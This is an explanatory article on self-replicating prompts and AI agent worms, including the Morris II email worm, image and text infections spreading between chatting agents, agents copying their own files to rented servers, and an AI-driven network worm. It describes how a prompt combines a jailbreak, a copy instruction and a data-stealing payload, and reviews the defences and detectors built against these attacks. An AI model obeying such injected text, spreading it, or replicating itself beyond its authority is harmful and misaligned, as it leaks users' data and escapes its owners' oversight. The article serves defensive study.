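# Self-replicating prompts and agent worms: replication without copying model weights

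## What is copied when an agent replicates without its weights?

A self-replicating prompt is text that causes a language model reading it to produce output that carries the same text, or a working equivalent, to other models. Only the text moves, by email, chat message or shared file, and it changes the behaviour of the AI agents that read it. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools, keep files and act over many steps. An agent worm is a self-replicating prompt together with channels that carry it from agent to agent without human help.

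The word "worm" comes from computer security. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that broke into Unix machines, copied itself onto them and spread from there. Spafford's *The Internet Worm* reports that it reached thousands of machines. The internet then connected only about 60,000, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. So many copies ran at once that machines slowed down. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, credits university staff with stopping it by taking the program apart and circulating patches, which cleared most computers within two or three days. Researchers who built an email worm for AI assistants in 2024 named it Morris II.

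Reynolds also distinguishes worms, which run independently, from viruses, which have to insert themselves into another program and wait for it to run. By that standard, a self-replicating prompt is closer to a virus, since text does nothing until an agent reads it. Researchers still call it a worm because it travels over networks by itself.

### The parts of an agent

The weights are the trained numbers that make up a language model. They settle what the model is able to do and a good deal of how it tends to respond, and copying them copies the model itself. A model without anything around it completes text and carries nothing over from one call to the next; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the word "stateless" for this. The rest of the agent is the harness, ordinary software that feeds the model text, runs its tools and stores its files. In *Agentic Large Language Models*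 (2026) the relation is a simple sum:

agent = model + harness

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness's work into six jobs: taking in observations, assembling the context, running the control loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking or limiting what happens. To spread, a prompt has to come in as an observation, reach the context, and cause an action that sends it onward. The prompt can survive a restart if the harness also stores it. A defender can use the checks and limits to interrupt the spread.

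The context is all the text the model reads at a given moment, including standing instructions, the conversation so far, tool results, and any documents the harness has added. In most agents, memory is a set of files or a database that the harness saves and later feeds back into the context. If the model's weights are fixed, a remembered fact therefore influences the next action the same way a newly arrived email does, as text in the context.

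Much of an agent can be ordinary text, as in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for agents that people talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes several OpenClaw agents run by a research group at Northeastern University. One file holds the agent's personality and values, another its operating rules, and a third its saved notes. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the harness puts the contents of these files into the model's context on the first turn of each new session. The agent can also edit the files, so it can change the text that shapes its later sessions.

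Two of the lab's agents, Ash and Quinn, run on the same model, Kimi K2.5. Ash manages a chat server for experiments on how agents interact. Quinn summarises AI news and, according to its introduction, prefers watching to speaking. Their weights are the same, so the difference has to come from their files, their owners and what has happened to them since. The agents or their human collaborators wrote these introductions, which are therefore better evidence of assigned roles than of measured behaviour. Each running session of an agent is an instance, and many instances can share one set of weights.

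Roughly, the weights determine how capable an agent is, the harness determines which actions it can take, and the text in its context steers what it does with both. These roles overlap, because an agent with permission to run commands can turn an instruction into a new ability. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the tools section of an agent's operating rules is guidance and does not control which tools exist. But when the Bau Lab agents needed email, they installed the software themselves and wrote down how they had done it.

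*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agency is "not located in the model alone" and arises from the model and its surroundings together. Copying an agent's text can therefore copy much of what makes it that agent, but the text does nothing until someone supplies a model and a harness. Much of what follows is about who supplies them.

### How text gets into the context

The most orderly route is an instruction file, a text file that the harness loads at each start. *AGENTS.md* is the home page of a common format for these files, used by more than 60,000 open-source software projects. Its example includes instructions for a coding agent to use single quotation marks and omit semicolons. Any agent that works on a project with such a file will follow these instructions in every session without its user having to ask. Instruction files can also prompt actions. If the file lists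 test commands, the agent will try to run them before it finishes a task.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds text to a model's input only when the text seems relevant. For example, if an employee asks a company assistant how many days of leave she has left, the system searches the company's documents, finds the staff handbook's paragraph on leave, and adds it to her question. The model can then answer from the handbook even if the handbook was not in its training data, but it also processes everything else in that paragraph.

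A prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, a cook might write on a recipe page that any AI reading it should finish with a joke about onions. A user who asks an agent for a shopping list from that recipe might then get the list followed by a joke they never asked for. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the cook's remark as text in the same context, and has no fully reliable way to tell which one has the authority to direct it.

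These routes combine. An injected instruction in a document store can stay there until someone's query retrieves it. One that gets into an agent's instruction file will reach every later session of that agent. A self-replicating prompt is an injection whose instructions include passing it on.

### Four kinds of replication

AI "replicating itself" can refer to at least four processes, which differ in what is copied and in how much is already in place at the destination.

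| Kind | What the process copies | Size | What the receiving side must provide | How defenders could stop the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight replication | The model's weights and the code to run them | About 1 terabyte for a large model | Storage and powerful processors | Guard the weights; shut down the hardware |
| Personality self-replication | The agent's instruction files, perhaps its notes and history | About 50 kilobytes, perhaps 1 megabyte with history | A server, a public harness, paid or free access to an existing model | Close the server; refuse the model calls; cut off the money; exploit flaws in the harness |
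| Self-replicating prompt | A passage of text | Small enough for a message or document | A running agent, with model, harness and a channel to other agents | Filter messages; limit what agents may send or save; clean files and memory |
| AI-driven computer worm | The worm's own harness and, on suitable machines, an openly available model | Program code, plus a model that fits in 80 gigabytes of processor memory | A machine with a security weakness; on some machines, a graphics processor (GPU) | Patch and monitor machines; divide the network into segments |

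Of the four, weight replication is the oldest worry in AI safety and the main focus of tests such as RepliBench. The terabyte in the table assumes a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. The text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, some twenty million times less. Adding the agent's history and to-do lists might bring the total to a megabyte. A slow home connection of ten megabits a second would upload that in under a second, but would take more than nine days to upload the terabyte.

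In *personality self-replication*, an agent copies those small files to a new machine and starts a new instance there, which calls an existing model over the network. In a harmless case, an owner might tell her agent to set up a copy of itself on a rented server. On its own, the agent rents the server with her account, installs the freely available harness, copies its files across and starts the program. There are then two agents with the same personality and standing aims, though no weights have been copied. Replication is more worrying when no human is paying attention any more, or when the agent is running scams.

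One objection to the name is that a persona comes from a prompt and a particular model's weights together, and that "scaffolded system" would describe an OpenClaw agent better. The reply is that "scaffolded system" sounds as if it includes the model, whereas the name is meant to convey that the model does not have to move.

Each technical step is within reach of current models. Paying for servers and model calls is harder. Free hosting covers some of the cost, and an owner may have left the agent a payment card. After that, the agent has to earn money, ask for it or steal it. People have set agents to work at trading, gig jobs and launching cryptocurrency tokens, but many of these attempts fail. It was also unclear in early 2026 how reliably such agents could manage long tasks without supervision.

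Defenders can use the same dependence to stop the agent. A hosting company can shut down the server if someone notices it, but from outside it looks like any other web application that calls a language model. A model provider can refuse the calls, though the agent may switch to another provider or to a model whose weights are public. Banks can block cards, but cryptocurrency is harder to block. Defenders can also exploit security flaws in the harness until its developers fix them, and internet carriers could filter its traffic. An agent that runs on an ordinary host and depends on one commercial model could therefore be easy to shut down, while one that uses an open model on a distributed network with no central operator could be very difficult to stop.

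This small kind of replication will plausibly arrive sooner than the theft of weights and do less damage. Stealing a leading model's weights means moving an enormous file out of a company that has reason to guard it. A model that could do that and then keep itself running would be capable enough for a takeover to be a real danger. Copying a few text files takes far less skill. The harms to expect from it are those of computer viruses: phishing, spam, fraud and wasted computing power. These can be hard to stop. Police from eight countries took down the Emotet malware network in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. Still, societies have lived with computer viruses, which have not threatened civilisation.

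The ranking by harm looks right for present models, but the same 50 kilobytes can call a stronger model next year. The argument about timing relies on the terabyte figure, which applies to large proprietary models.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm that uses a smaller, public model. The worm, built by a team centred on the University of Toronto, breaks into machines by conventional hacking, with a language model working out a separate approach for each target. When it captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. Captured machines without a suitable GPU run only the harness and send queries to those that have the model. The model is an unmodified open-weight release from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Its weights are therefore at most about a twelfth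 of the terabyte, and nobody has to steal them because anyone may download them.

In 15 week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm gained privileged control of 23.1 machines on average and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, about 62 percent of the network. It didn't rely on a commercial model provider, so no provider could have cut it off. The researchers made the worm's task easier by planting at least one weakness in every machine, installing no defensive software, leaving every machine reachable from every other, and writing tools that handled most of the copying. Even so, fewer than half of the individual break-in attempts succeeded, and the worm took about five days to reach half the network. The trials are strong evidence that the parts of such a worm can work together, but they are a poor guide to how it would spread on a well-kept corporate network.

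Guan and colleagues distinguish their worm from prompts that spread through AI applications, where the language model is mainly the target or the means of spreading. A self-replicating prompt needs no Toronto-style break-in or new server, because it recruits agents that are already running, whose owners have paid for the model and connected the email account. A successful prompt infection changes how an existing agent behaves, whereas a successful personality self-replication creates a new agent. Closing rogue servers would not help much against prompt infection, because the infected agents run on legitimate users' servers. Since the text is not tied to any set of weights, the sender and receiver can run different models, though text that sways one may not sway another.

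### Terms for describing the spread

The vocabulary comes partly from epidemiology and partly from the study of computer viruses. A *host*, or infected agent, is an agent instance whose behaviour a spreading prompt has changed. (In network security a host is a machine, which is how Guan and colleagues use the word.) A *hop* is one transmission from a host to a new agent. For example, the onion joke could come with a request to pass the request along. If one agent emailed this prompt to a second, which told the joke and forwarded the prompt to a third, which also told the joke, the prompt would have made two hops.

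The *payload* is whatever the prompt makes its host do besides passing it on. Here it is the joke, but it could also be leaking a file. A replicator can do harm without a payload, as the Morris worm did in 1988, when the number of copies alone overloaded machines.

The *reproduction number* is the average number of new hosts that one host produces. Sustained growth needs a value above one. If the number stays at two, one host produces two new hosts at the first hop, four at the second and eight at the third. If it stays at 0.8, the chain reaches an average of five hosts, including the original, before it dies out. The number applies to a prompt in a particular population of agents, and it falls as fewer agents remain open to infection. Similarly, in the Toronto trials, the number of infected machines rose at a steady rate at first, then slowed as the difficult ones remained.

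*Fidelity* is how much of the original content or goal survives a hop. Copying a file normally preserves it exactly, so weights and instruction files normally arrive intact, although an agent may alter its files afterwards. Program code can also change when a language model controls it. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* reports that when copies of the Toronto worm crashed on certain machines because of a faulty check, the parent removed the check and tried again. A prompt is more likely to change than files or code, because at each hop a model reads it and writes something new, and may shorten it, paraphrase it or drop half. If every hop kept nine tenths of what arrived, about a third of the original would be left after ten hops. But a paraphrase works as well as the original if it still gets the next agent to tell the joke and forward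 the request.

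## How did the 2024 email worm copy itself?

Morris II spreads through AI email assistants that search a user's old mail before they write. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built the worm and tested it on assistants they had programmed themselves, so that it could not escape into a real mail service. They published the paper in March 2024 and revised it in January 2025, with different emails, newer models and a detector. The worm works the same way in both versions, but the tests differ so much that their figures should not be mixed.

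### From one mailbox to the next

Suppose an attacker emails a self-replicating prompt to Ben, whose assistant uses RAG. The assistant saves the email in a database of Ben's correspondence. Later, Carla writes to Ben about a contract. To draft a reply, the assistant searches the database for related emails and retrieves the attacker's message. The model reads it alongside Carla's email and writes a reply that answers her question, includes some of Ben's private information and repeats the prompt. The reply goes to Carla, whose assistant saves it. Her assistant can then copy the prompt into its reply to the next person who writes to her.

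The search uses an embedding model, which turns each email into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The assistant compares Carla's email with everything in the database and passes the closest matches to the language model. If it passes on 20 emails, the planted one has to be among the 20 closest. The attacker doesn't control what Carla writes, so they can't decide when the planted email is retrieved. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 prompt-based attacks, calls this kind of persistence retrieval-dependent.

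According to the January 2025 version, an application is at risk if it accepts messages from outsiders, adds them to its database automatically, exchanges messages with other users' copies of the application, and uses retrieved text to write those messages. Cohen and colleagues judged that the email assistants in Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini for Workspace met all four conditions, but they did not attack either one. They had reported the first version's findings to OpenAI and Google before publishing them. Google replied on 30 January 2024 that the behaviour was intended, though its AI red team, which looks for weaknesses in Google's systems, later asked to meet them.

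### What the prompt has to do

The prompt has three functions. One part gains priority, so that the model follows the attacker's text over its usual rules; such text is called a jailbreak. Another part tells the model to reproduce the whole prompt in its output. The third describes the payload, for example collecting private details from the other emails in the context. Cohen and colleagues write the requirement like this:

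G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

G is the language model, and the sign ‖ joins pieces of text. The jailbreak is *j*, the instruction to reproduce is *r*, and the payload instruction is *m*. *Pre* and *suf* are harmless text before and after, such as the answer to Carla's question. The payload's result, *p₂*, appears only on the right because the model creates it. The model outputs the sequence *j, r, m* unchanged, so the output can serve as the next model's input and the process can repeat. The harmless text and the stolen details change at every hop.

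The worm's prompt makes a model produce another prompt, whereas most prompts make it produce data, such as a summary. Cohen and colleagues compare this to older attacks such as SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name, and the database runs it.

Ben's private information goes to whoever is writing to him, not to the attacker, because the prompt can change what an email contains but not where the application sends it. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim of this payload as embarrassing users. Attackers could spread advertising, propaganda and links to fraudulent websites in the same way.

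### What "zero-click" means

Morris II is a "zero-click" worm because nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link, whereas the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 ran only when someone clicked on an attached file. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Morris II still needs the application to index, retrieve and process the planted text by itself. An assistant that does not save incoming mail for later searches would stop the worm at the first step.

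The term also covers attacks in which people play a part. In the January 2025 design, a user asks for a draft and then sends it. Anyone who read the draft would find a strange block of instructions and a list of confidential details under the normal reply. Attackers can make the instructions invisible, but the stolen details would still show. In the March 2024 version, Cohen and colleagues accept that human approval can stop the worm, though they consider it bad practice to rely on users to make up for a system flaw. Approval also offers no protection if the assistant sends replies without asking.

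### The March 2024 tests

For the text version of the worm, Cohen and colleagues used 50 real emails from one author's academic account, half received and half sent. They tested GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. For each of the 25 received emails, they put the other 49 and the planted message in the database and asked the assistant for a reply. They did this with ten context sizes, from 5 to 50 emails, which made 250 queries in all.

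With a larger context, the assistant was more likely to retrieve the planted email, but the model was less likely to follow it. The table gives the results for Gemini Pro. Its third column shows the average stored email's chance of being retrieved, which is 20 percent if the assistant fetches 10 emails out of 50.

| Emails in the context | Chance of fetching the planted email | Chance of fetching an average email | Chance that the model then copies the prompt and delivers the payload | Emails received per new infection |
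|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 10–30% | 100% | 10–20 |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–60% | 40–80% | 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 70–100% | 0–30% | about 10 |

In small contexts, the search found the planted email less often than an average one. It found the planted email often in large contexts mainly because the assistant was fetching most of the mailbox. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in contexts of up to 10 emails, with perfect copying and a new infection every 10 to 20 emails. For contexts of 35 or more emails, the paper gives two contradictory sets of GPT-4 figures, so neither is safe to use.

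The other version of the worm used an image and did not depend on retrieval. The assistant used LLaVA, an open model that reads both pictures and text, to label each incoming email as spam, something to answer or something to forward. The researchers took a real advertisement from a drone maker, which LLaVA had labelled as spam, and slightly changed the attached picture. LLaVA then labelled the same email for forwarding and chose which contacts should get it. The infection triggered the next hop without waiting for another message.

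LLaVA only had to output the right label, and ordinary forwarding software copied the picture. This makes the image version a borderline case of a self-replicating prompt, but it also removes the risk that the model garbles the text. To work out the changes to the picture, the attacker needs access to the model's weights or to a similar model. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often the image spread, reasoning that a forwarded email propagates by definition. They measured which contacts LLaVA chose in 80 runs with eight emails as context. It picked each of the first three senders in the list less than 34 percent of the time and each of the last five more than half the time. The tests show that a picture can trigger forwarding, but not how far it would spread in a network of different assistants.

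### The January 2025 tests

The revised paper drops the image and uses the Enron dataset, a public collection of emails from the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Cohen and colleagues picked 20 employees at random and took 50 received and 50 sent emails from each, or 2,000 emails. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote most of the new emails. The researchers counted the prompt as copied only if the output contained it word for word. This probably understates the spread, since a slightly altered copy may work as well.

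Retrieval depended heavily on the harmless text at the start of the planted email. When the assistant fetched 70 percent of the mailbox, it retrieved the planted email 77.1 percent of the time if the email opened with a paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5 percent if it opened with a message of congratulations. Retrieval also depended on the embedding model. With the Enron opening and 60 percent of the mailbox fetched, Google's embedding model retrieved the worm 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 19.9 percent for the small version of GTE, an open family of embedding models, 34.7 percent for the base version and 34.0 percent for the large one.

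These rates are not high given how much of the mailbox the assistant fetched. If it fetches 60 percent, an average email is in the context 60 percent of the time, and even with Google's model the assistant fetched the worm slightly less often than that. In the 70 percent test, the Enron opening did a little better than an average email would, and the congratulations did far worse.

The researchers measured the whole process by running 1,000 trials of each of three tasks: answering an email, expanding a user's draft, and writing a new email from a subject line. With 20 emails in the context, retrieval, copying and the payload all succeeded for about 20 percent of replies and expanded drafts. The success rate was lower for new emails because a subject line gave the search little text to match and seldom mentioned Enron.

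The researchers also tested how well the prompt survives repeated copying. They put the 20 employees in a random order and had the model write an email for the first, with the worm in its context. They passed the output to the second employee's assistant, and so on, and repeated the exercise with 50 different orders. Gemini 1.5 Flash copied the prompt and delivered the payload more than 90 percent of the time until the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80 percent, depending on the size of the context. The test measured only how reliably the model copied the prompt and delivered the payload, because the researchers placed the worm in each context themselves instead of relying on the search to retrieve it.

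With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100 percent for all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped to 64 percent. A steady loss of only about 2 percent per hop would produce that drop. These results are no evidence that more capable models resist better. Copying a long passage exactly depends on following instructions well, and a model that is good at this may also be good at spreading a worm, unless its developer has trained it to recognise the attack.

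The payload was less reliable than the copying. In a separate test, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to collect email addresses from the emails in its context. When it searched 10 emails, 26 percent of the addresses it listed were not in them, and with 100 emails, 37 percent were not. It often made up a plausible address from a person's name. The researchers counted the payload as a success if it leaked even one real item, so a successful leak could also include many made-up ones.

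### How many emails one infection takes

The chance that a generated email carries the worm is the chance that the search retrieves the prompt, multiplied by the chance that the model then reproduces it. Suppose the assistant retrieves the planted email for one message in four and the model copies it in four out of five of those cases:

0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20

One email in five is then infectious, so five emails produce one expected new host (1 ÷ 0.20 = 5). The two inputs are illustrative, but the result matches the January 2025 rate of 20 percent, from which Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm should reach a new client about every five emails. Their rate also requires the payload to succeed, although the worm can spread even if the payload fails.

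Five is an average, and there is about a one in three chance that five emails in a row infect nobody (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It takes eleven to make at least one infection 90 percent likely. The calculation also assumes that every recipient has a vulnerable assistant that is not already infected. If only half of them do, the average doubles to ten emails. But the prompt stays in Ben's database until someone removes it, so even a low infection rate per email can produce several new hosts if Ben writes a lot.

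Mailbox size matters more than any of this. If the system fetches 20 emails, an average email has a 20 percent chance of being selected from a mailbox of 100, but only a 0.4 percent chance from a mailbox of 5,000. If copying still succeeded 80 percent of the time, the worm would have to send about 310 emails to infect one new host, instead of five or six. An attacker can raise the chance of selection by writing text that resembles much of the victim's mail. But the experiments used mailboxes far smaller than those of most office workers, which made the worm look more infectious than it would have in larger ones.

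A peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each client infects 20 new ones within one to three days. At one infection per five emails, infecting 20 clients takes 100 generated emails, or between 33 and 100 a day, all to people whose assistants are vulnerable and not yet infected. The result is better read as the worm's speed among busy users in a laboratory network than as a forecast for real email.

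### The Virtual Donkey detector

A worm that copies itself word for word leaves the same passage in the model's input and output. Cohen and colleagues used this repetition to build a detector called the Virtual Donkey. It compares each new draft with every email in the model's input, using three standard measures of shared wording. A small statistical classifier then uses the highest score on each measure to determine whether to warn the user. The check is fast and takes little compute because it doesn't call a language model a second time.

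The training and test data came from 100 Enron employees and contained 10,000 drafts, half of them infected. On the 30 percent that the researchers kept for testing, the detector caught every infected draft (a true-positive rate of 1.0) and raised a false alarm on 1.5 percent of the clean ones, about one in 66. They got this result by setting the alarm threshold at the point where no infected draft slipped through. They then tried unfamiliar material, with these results:

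| What the detector faced | Infected drafts caught, standard threshold | False alarms, standard threshold | False alarms if it must catch every infected draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of email and prompt as in training | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 20 unseen jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Unseen payload: cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Unseen payload: fraudulent link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
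| Unseen payload: supermarket advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails instead of Enron's | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The abstract of the January 2025 version describes the detector as robust against unseen worms. That is fair at the standard threshold, where the detector caught nearly all of them. But it could not keep its perfect detection rate on unseen jailbreaks without flagging almost half of all clean emails, and users would then soon ignore the warnings.

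Catching nearly all infected drafts may be enough to stop an outbreak. If a host would otherwise infect 20 others and the detector misses 1.2 percent of infected drafts, the reproduction number falls to 0.24 and the worm dies out. If the detector misses 6.4 percent, as it did with the Clinton emails, the reproduction number is 1.28 and the worm keeps spreading slowly. Both figures assume that users never send a flagged draft and that misses occur at random. If the detector consistently missed one particular wording, that wording could spread as though there were no detector. Cohen and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who design their text to evade it, and they say it may be vulnerable to such attacks.

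The researchers also considered other defences, each with a drawback. A second language model could review every draft, but this would be slow and expensive. The assistant could store only mail from known senders, or only mail the user has answered, but it would then have less to draw on when writing. A length limit would flag many legitimate long emails. The March 2024 version also suggests rewording every output so that no passage survives intact, or not adding new mail to the database at all.

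### Later work on retrieval and copying

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeats the attack and reports that it still works against more recent AI deployments. It is harder to tell whether a planted email in a large collection would reach the model.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested this on 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. They added one malicious text per question, and without special preparation it never appeared in the top five results. They also report that opening with a paragraph about the company, as Morris II did, had a retrieval rate of effectively zero in their setting. This fits the arithmetic on mailbox size, since an unremarkable text can get into the top 20 of 100 emails but not into the top five of a million documents.

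The barrier is not secure, however. Chang and colleagues used an automated search to find a short opening for each text, matched to a particular question. With these openings, the text reached the top five results nearly every time in most collections and usually more than 80 percent of the time in the hardest. Finding an opening cost as little as 21 US cents. Larger and newer embedding models were no safer than small ones. The attack worked less well when the attacker prepared the text for one embedding model and the system used another, and in one such pairing it succeeded only 10 percent of the time. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine several search methods or re-rank the results before passing them to the model, and these measures might stop the attack.

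Chang and colleagues also tested a worm on an email agent with Enron mail, using ten common questions and five runs. The planted email contained instructions to include a fraudulent link and pass on the self-replicating text. When the researchers assumed that the agent had retrieved this email, GPT-4o included the link 77 percent of the time but the self-replicating text only 1 percent. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, included the link 87 percent of the time and the text 83 percent. With a real search and the most effective prepared opening, GPT-4o passed on the text 18 percent of the time and GPT-4o mini 64 percent.

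GPT-4o therefore usually delivered the payload without passing on the worm. Such an attack does harm once but does not spread, which is a reason to measure payload delivery and replication separately. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's caution about openly harmful wording, such as the word "worm". If so, its resistance may depend on the prompt's wording, and a low success rate with one wording is weak evidence about others. The reported success rates may also overstate how well a worm would spread, since Chang and colleagues prepared each planted email for the question the user then asked. After the first hop, the text would land in a mailbox where people ask other questions.

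Newer assistants may also run several searches for a single task, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that each search is another opportunity to encounter planted text. If one search had a 2 percent chance of retrieving the worm, ten independent searches would have an 18 percent chance. A larger mailbox makes each search less likely to retrieve the planted email, but running more searches partly offsets this.

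How current models would respond to it is less certain. The copying rates in the March 2024 and January 2025 versions of the Morris II paper, and in Chang and colleagues' work, all come from models released in 2024 or earlier. A current model could copy it more faithfully if it follows instructions better, or refuse if it has been better trained against prompt injection.

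## How do such prompts pass between agents that work together?

Agents that work as a team message each other constantly and act on those messages as part of their job, so a prompt has many more chances to spread than Morris II did, which could spread only when somebody wrote an email. Experiments on this began in February 2024, the month before the first Morris II paper, with pictures passed between small chatbots. By 2026 researchers were testing worms on agent software with tens of thousands of running copies.

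### A picture passed between paired agents

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that chat in pairs. Each agent has a role, a short chat history and an album of up to ten pictures. In every round, the simulation splits the agents at random into questioners and answerers. A questioner plans what to talk about, retrieves a matching picture from its album and sends it with a question. The answerer replies, and the simulation adds the picture to the answerer's album. If the album is already full, the oldest picture drops out.

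Any picture can spread under these rules, even a harmless one. For the attack, the researchers slightly altered a picture's pixels, or only its border, until the search favoured it whatever the questioner had planned and the model responded to it with a harmful sentence they had chosen. This required the model's weights and chat records from a separate group of 64 agents. As in the image version of Morris II, ordinary software copies the picture.

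Gu and colleagues describe the spread with this equation:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here *c* is the share of agents carrying the picture. The infection rate *β* is the chance that a questioner with the picture passes it to an answerer without it. The recovery rate *γ* is the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round, which happens when newer pictures push it out of the album. The equation includes *c*(1 − *c*) because a new infection requires a carrier to meet a non-carrier. It divides by two because only one agent in each chatting pair, the questioner, can infect the other.

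The picture persists if β > 2γ, and the share of carriers then settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise it dies out. Early on, a carrier infects β/2 agents per round and stays a carrier for 1/γ rounds, so it infects β/(2γ) agents in total. This is the reproduction number, and the picture persists when it is above one. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the reproduction number is four, and three quarters of the agents end up as carriers. If γ rose to 0.4, the picture would disappear. A defence can therefore work by making infection rarer or recovery faster.

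Researchers placed a picture in one album in a population of 256 agents running LLaVA-1.5, and by round 24 nearly all of the agents were producing the harmful sentence. In the largest run, with a million agents, the researchers put the picture in 1,024 albums to save computing time, although the caption of the paper's main chart describes a single infected agent. Almost every agent was infected before round 32. Starting from one agent would probably only have delayed this, since growth is exponential at first. By the paper's formula, infecting a population a thousand times larger takes only about 14 more rounds when β = 1 and γ = 0.

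Gu and colleagues also tried a written instruction to spread harmful content and a picture with instructions written on it, but neither infected any agents. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that may not have followed instructions well enough to pass them on.

Some pictures with very slight alterations kept spreading while their carriers stopped producing the harmful sentence. This partly reflects strict scoring, because the researchers counted only exact matches and many carriers produced something close. In another test, half the agents ran LLaVA and half ran InstructBLIP, another small open model. Nearly all of both kinds became infected, but the researchers had designed the picture using both models. An attacker who didn't know which models the agents ran would have a harder job.

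These models are long out of date, but the equation still applies to anything that spreads through random pairings and wears off at a steady rate.

### Text passed along a chain and through a crowd

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that text prompts could spread between agents, which they had failed to do with LLaVA eight months earlier. The paper tested teams of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent reads an email, a PDF or a web page, and then a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer refine the result. An infected document makes the first agent drop its task, carry out the payload and repeat the whole text to the next agent. The text can include a running note that each agent adds to. In the data-theft test, one agent read personal records from a file, and another, which could write code, tried to send them out.

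The researchers compared the self-replicating prompt with a non-replicating one that made the first agent give the second an order. They used 360 pairings of a user's request with an attack. When every agent could see the full message history, replication raised the success rate of scams, malware links and manipulated content by 13.92 percent for GPT-4o and by 209 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For data theft, replication helped with three agents, but with more agents the non-replicating prompt did 8.48 percent better on average. Replication required each agent to copy a long text as well as do its part of the theft, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

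When agents saw only part of the history, the replicating text succeeded about 20 percent less often, because a single agent that failed to copy it stopped it from spreading further. But the simple order, which didn't replicate, rarely got past the second agent. Replication therefore matters most where agents see little of each other's work, which is also how a careful designer might set up a team.

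Lee and Tiwari also asked whether stronger models were less prone to infection. Overall, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted infection more often than GPT-4o, but largely because it failed to carry out the malicious prompt. GPT-4o was better at both recognising attacks and carrying them out. Among the attacks that failed, GPT-4o had ignored 66 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 9 percent. (The paper's text calls these shares of all attacks, but the chart behind them breaks down the reasons for failure.) GPT-3.5 Turbo more often did nothing, produced an error or copied only part of the prompt.

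Lee and Tiwari rightly conclude that stronger models are not inherently safer, but results from two models made by one company can't show that stronger models are generally less safe. Chang and colleagues' worm, for example, spread less through GPT-4o than through the weaker GPT-4o mini.

In the second experiment, between 10 and 50 GPT-4o agents lived in a simulated town and talked in random pairs instead of a fixed chain. The researchers infected one agent by overwriting its standing instructions. The prompt reached all 10 agents after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 after about 10.7. Lee and Tiwari describe the spread as more efficient in larger groups because the time grew more slowly than the population, but this is true of any process that starts by doubling. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so 10 agents need at least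 four turns and 50 need at least six. Compared with those minimums, the prompt spread more slowly in the larger town.

Memory affected the spread more than group size did. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen by how recent, relevant and important they were, and a language model scored the importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the infectious prompt an average of 1.94, so agents recalled other memories instead and the infection died out after about three turns. When the researchers added a sentence aimed at the scoring model, the score rose to 10 and the prompt spread to every agent.

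Lee and Tiwari proposed a simple defence, which labels each message with the name of the agent that sent it. On its own, the label reduced successful attacks by only 5 percent. Marking the text from other agents with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76 percent succeeded after the researchers changed the prompt to get round it. This is a reason to be wary of any defence that nobody has yet tried to beat. Together, the label and the symbol stopped all attacks, while the label and an added warning in the instructions let through 3 percent. All the attacks were handwritten, and the researchers accept that automatically generated ones might do better.

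### An instruction reworded at every step

A malicious instruction can also spread without any agent copying it, because agents in a team delegate work to each other. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager, a safety consultant and a technician that writes code for a robot. Shortly after work began, they sent one agent an instruction to mix chemicals that would explode. They never sent it to the manager, which had authority over the others, or to the technician, which would probably have obeyed without telling the other agents.

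In one run, the safety consultant received the instruction and told the modelling specialist to drop everything for an urgent customer order. The specialist told the manager, the manager told the technician to prepare the robot, and the technician wrote the code. The wording changed with each of the three messages. In the last one, the manager referred to safety protocols "as confirmed with Faraday" (the consultant's name in the simulation), so the request had gained a false safety approval.

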